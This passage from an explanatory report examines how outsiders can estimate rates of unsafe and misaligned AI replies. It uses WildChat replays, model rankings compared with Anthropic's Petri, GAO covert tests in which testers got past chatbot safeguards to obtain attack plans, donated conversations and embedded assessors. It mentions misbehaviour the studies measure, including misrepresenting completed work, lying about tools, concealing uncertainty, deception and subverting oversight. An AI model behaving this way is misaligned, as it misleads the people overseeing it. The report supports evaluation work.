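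Part of the error arises because unsafe replies are rare. Unsafe answers about self-harm occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in real use, so even a representative sample of 100,000 replies would contain only about four. A larger replay would reduce this error, but not the error from sampling users who differ from the model's actual users.

Predictions were much worse for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. The average error for these was about 37 times as large as for the others. Since nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large misses probably account for most of that gap. It makes sense that predictions were worse for these behaviours, because WildChat's users were chatting with models rather than giving them long tasks with tools. The other behaviours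 include all the kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violence, so WildChat is better suited to measuring harmful content than agents' misbehaviour.

Researchers can find new model failures by replaying old conversations. When GPT-5.1 wrote new responses to WildChat conversations, it used its browser as a calculator about as often as in real use, although this habit didn't exist when people wrote the messages.

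Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. The table shows how much this matters in each check. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on WildChat as in real use, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
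| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour, with reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour, without reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |
| Choosing between models | Right 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation 0.57 |

Losing access to the reasoning increased the error only moderately on average, and in the paper the difference could be due to chance. But in the blog post, the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty. The grader doesn't need the reasoning to assess disallowed content, so the problem doesn't arise there.

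An outsider's estimates would probably be somewhat less accurate than these figures suggest, because OpenAI replayed the conversations with the same safety layers it used when measuring real traffic. A researcher who sends them through OpenAI's API may get a model without ChatGPT's system prompt or filters. Williams and colleagues also note that WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict failures better for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models. They encourage other developers to run the same check on their own traffic.

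### Ranking 15 models

Anyone can download WildChat, so researchers can use it to compare models from competing companies, which don't share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. They asked GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned, and ranked the models by the share of replies flagged. They didn't apply OpenAI's policy because the developers draw the line between allowed and disallowed content in different places.

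They then compared their ranking with published results from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri instead generates synthetic conversations over several turns, designed to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception, help with misuse, or attempts to undermine human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order.

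This is surprising, because ordinary chats from 2023 seem unlikely to reveal which model would deceive its overseers. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models may differ in a general quality of safety that affects both their everyday answers and their behaviour in high-stakes situations. If so, a cheap test on ordinary conversations would also be informative about rare and serious failures. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as made-up facts or agreeing too readily to requests. In that case, the two tools agree because both detect common mistakes, and neither ranking reveals much about the serious failures that Petri is meant to find.

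One check would be to remove the ordinary failures from Petri's results and see whether the rankings still match. Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Newer models do better in both sets of results, and two tests that share such a trend will rank models similarly even if they measure different things. Sheahan and Carroll also had to use release dates to infer the names of some models in the Petri results.

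The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models, which follow similar policies. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against bias, since strong favouritism would probably have moved OpenAI's models up relative to their positions in Anthropic's results. A judge from a third company would have been a more direct test.

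The ranking also doesn't provide rates of harmful output. "Anything misaligned" covers far more than content policy violations, and the share of replies counted as misaligned depends on how strict GPT-5.4 is.

### Covert tests of live products

Outsiders can also test a product by posing as ordinary users. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814, November 2026) reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO tested two on a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two on attacks on the electrical grid. Safeguards were triggered in every case, leading for example to refusals or account suspensions, but the testers got past them.

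Unlike most laboratory tests, this one covered the whole product, including account suspensions, which a test of single requests to a model would miss. GAO also did what most laboratory tests don't and checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, so the plans weren't just confident but useless answers that a judge had mistaken for dangerous ones. GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

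A single verified success proves that safeguards can fail. GAO's result would refute a developer's claim that its safeguards always stop such plans. But if the testers had given up after 12 hours, they would have shown only that this team didn't succeed in that time.

But GAO's "four out of four" isn't a rate, because the testers could keep trying until something worked, and GAO's summary doesn't give the number of requests they sent or the number that failed. It is an any-of-K result with an unknown K. Even if the four tests had been a random sample of all the attempts that skilled testers might make, four successes would show only that such testers succeed more than about 40 percent of the time. The sample wasn't random, because GAO chose the scenarios for their seriousness, and even a random sample of such attempts wouldn't measure how often ordinary users receive dangerous material. The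 test also can't rank the four products, because each was tested on only one scenario, and not all on the same one.

Covert testers can measure a rate if they fix the list of requests and the number of attempts in advance and report every result. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran hundreds of tests in which they posed as teenagers planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots gave usable help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). That figure is a share of chatbots. The tests can also give the share of requests that got such help, but only for requests the testers wrote. To convert that share into a rate in use, they would need to know how often real teenagers make such requests and how they word them.

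### Donated conversations and incident reports

Users can also donate conversations they have already had, but they choose which ones to share, and this can skew the measured rate. ShareGPT, for example, is a collection of single ChatGPT conversations that people picked out and posted to show others, whereas WildChat recorded everything its users wrote. The *WildChat* paper reports that an automatic moderation tool flagged 0.16 percent of user messages in ShareGPT and 6.05 percent in WildChat. Neither figure is likely to be right for ChatGPT as a whole. WildChat's may well be too high, because free and anonymous access could have attracted people who wanted to write explicit material.

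If 1 percent of all conversations contain a harmful request and people who donate their chats hold back nine out of ten of these, only about 0.1 percent of the donated conversations will contain one. Asking for complete chat histories would reduce this undercount, but people with sensitive histories may still refuse.

Donated conversations are more reliable for measuring how a model handles one kind of request than for measuring how common that kind is. Researchers could therefore use donations to measure how often the model answers such requests unsafely, and use the developer's figure for how common they are. For example, suppose a model answered 2 percent of donated messages with signs of suicidal thoughts unsafely. OpenAI estimates that such messages make up 0.05 percent of all messages, which would imply about one unsafe answer per 100,000 messages. This works only if people who donate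 such messages write roughly like those who don't.

Incident reports describe real failures, sometimes with their consequences, but they rarely include the number of conversations that went well. They also miss most failures. If a company receives 40 reports in a year, that could mean 4,000 failures at a reporting rate of one in a hundred, or 40,000 at one in a thousand. If a news story doubles the share of people who report, failures will appear to have doubled. Reports are especially poor for counting accepted harmful requests, because a person who got help with a crime has no reason to complain. They are more useful for discovering kinds of failure that no test covers.

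Many organisations don't collect such reports. Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use AI chat tools in clinical work. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found no reporting mechanism specific to AI, which limits the department's ability to monitor errors. The inspector general's report, VA OIG (2026), adds that the department doesn't centrally evaluate the prompts its clinicians use. It counted 10,997 active users in 90 days on one internal forum about AI. This count of forum users shows wide interest, but it can't serve as the denominator of an error rate.

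### Assessors inside the companies

The most direct solution is to let outsiders see the private data. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

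Among outsiders, only an assessor with access to logs could draw a fresh random sample of conversations, have independent people label it, and compare the result with the developer's forecast. The independent labels would also test the developer's grader, which makes the same mistakes before and after a release. However, none of the published plans for the pilots includes such a measurement. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's plan comes closest. It will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but this work concerns alignment rather than harmful requests.

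The companies also control how much the assessors see and publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). However, Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

An early assessment at Anthropic shows why that right matters. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and describes which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much they must trust METR's judgement, but they can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions were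 meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. A rate of unsafe replies, published with the sample size and the grader's error rates, would reveal much less of that information, so the same objection would be weaker.

These arrangements are also voluntary, and a company could end them or narrow their scope. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends laws that require transparency from chatbot companies, so that independent overseers have evidence. A modest first step would be to require companies to publish how common each kind of sensitive request is.
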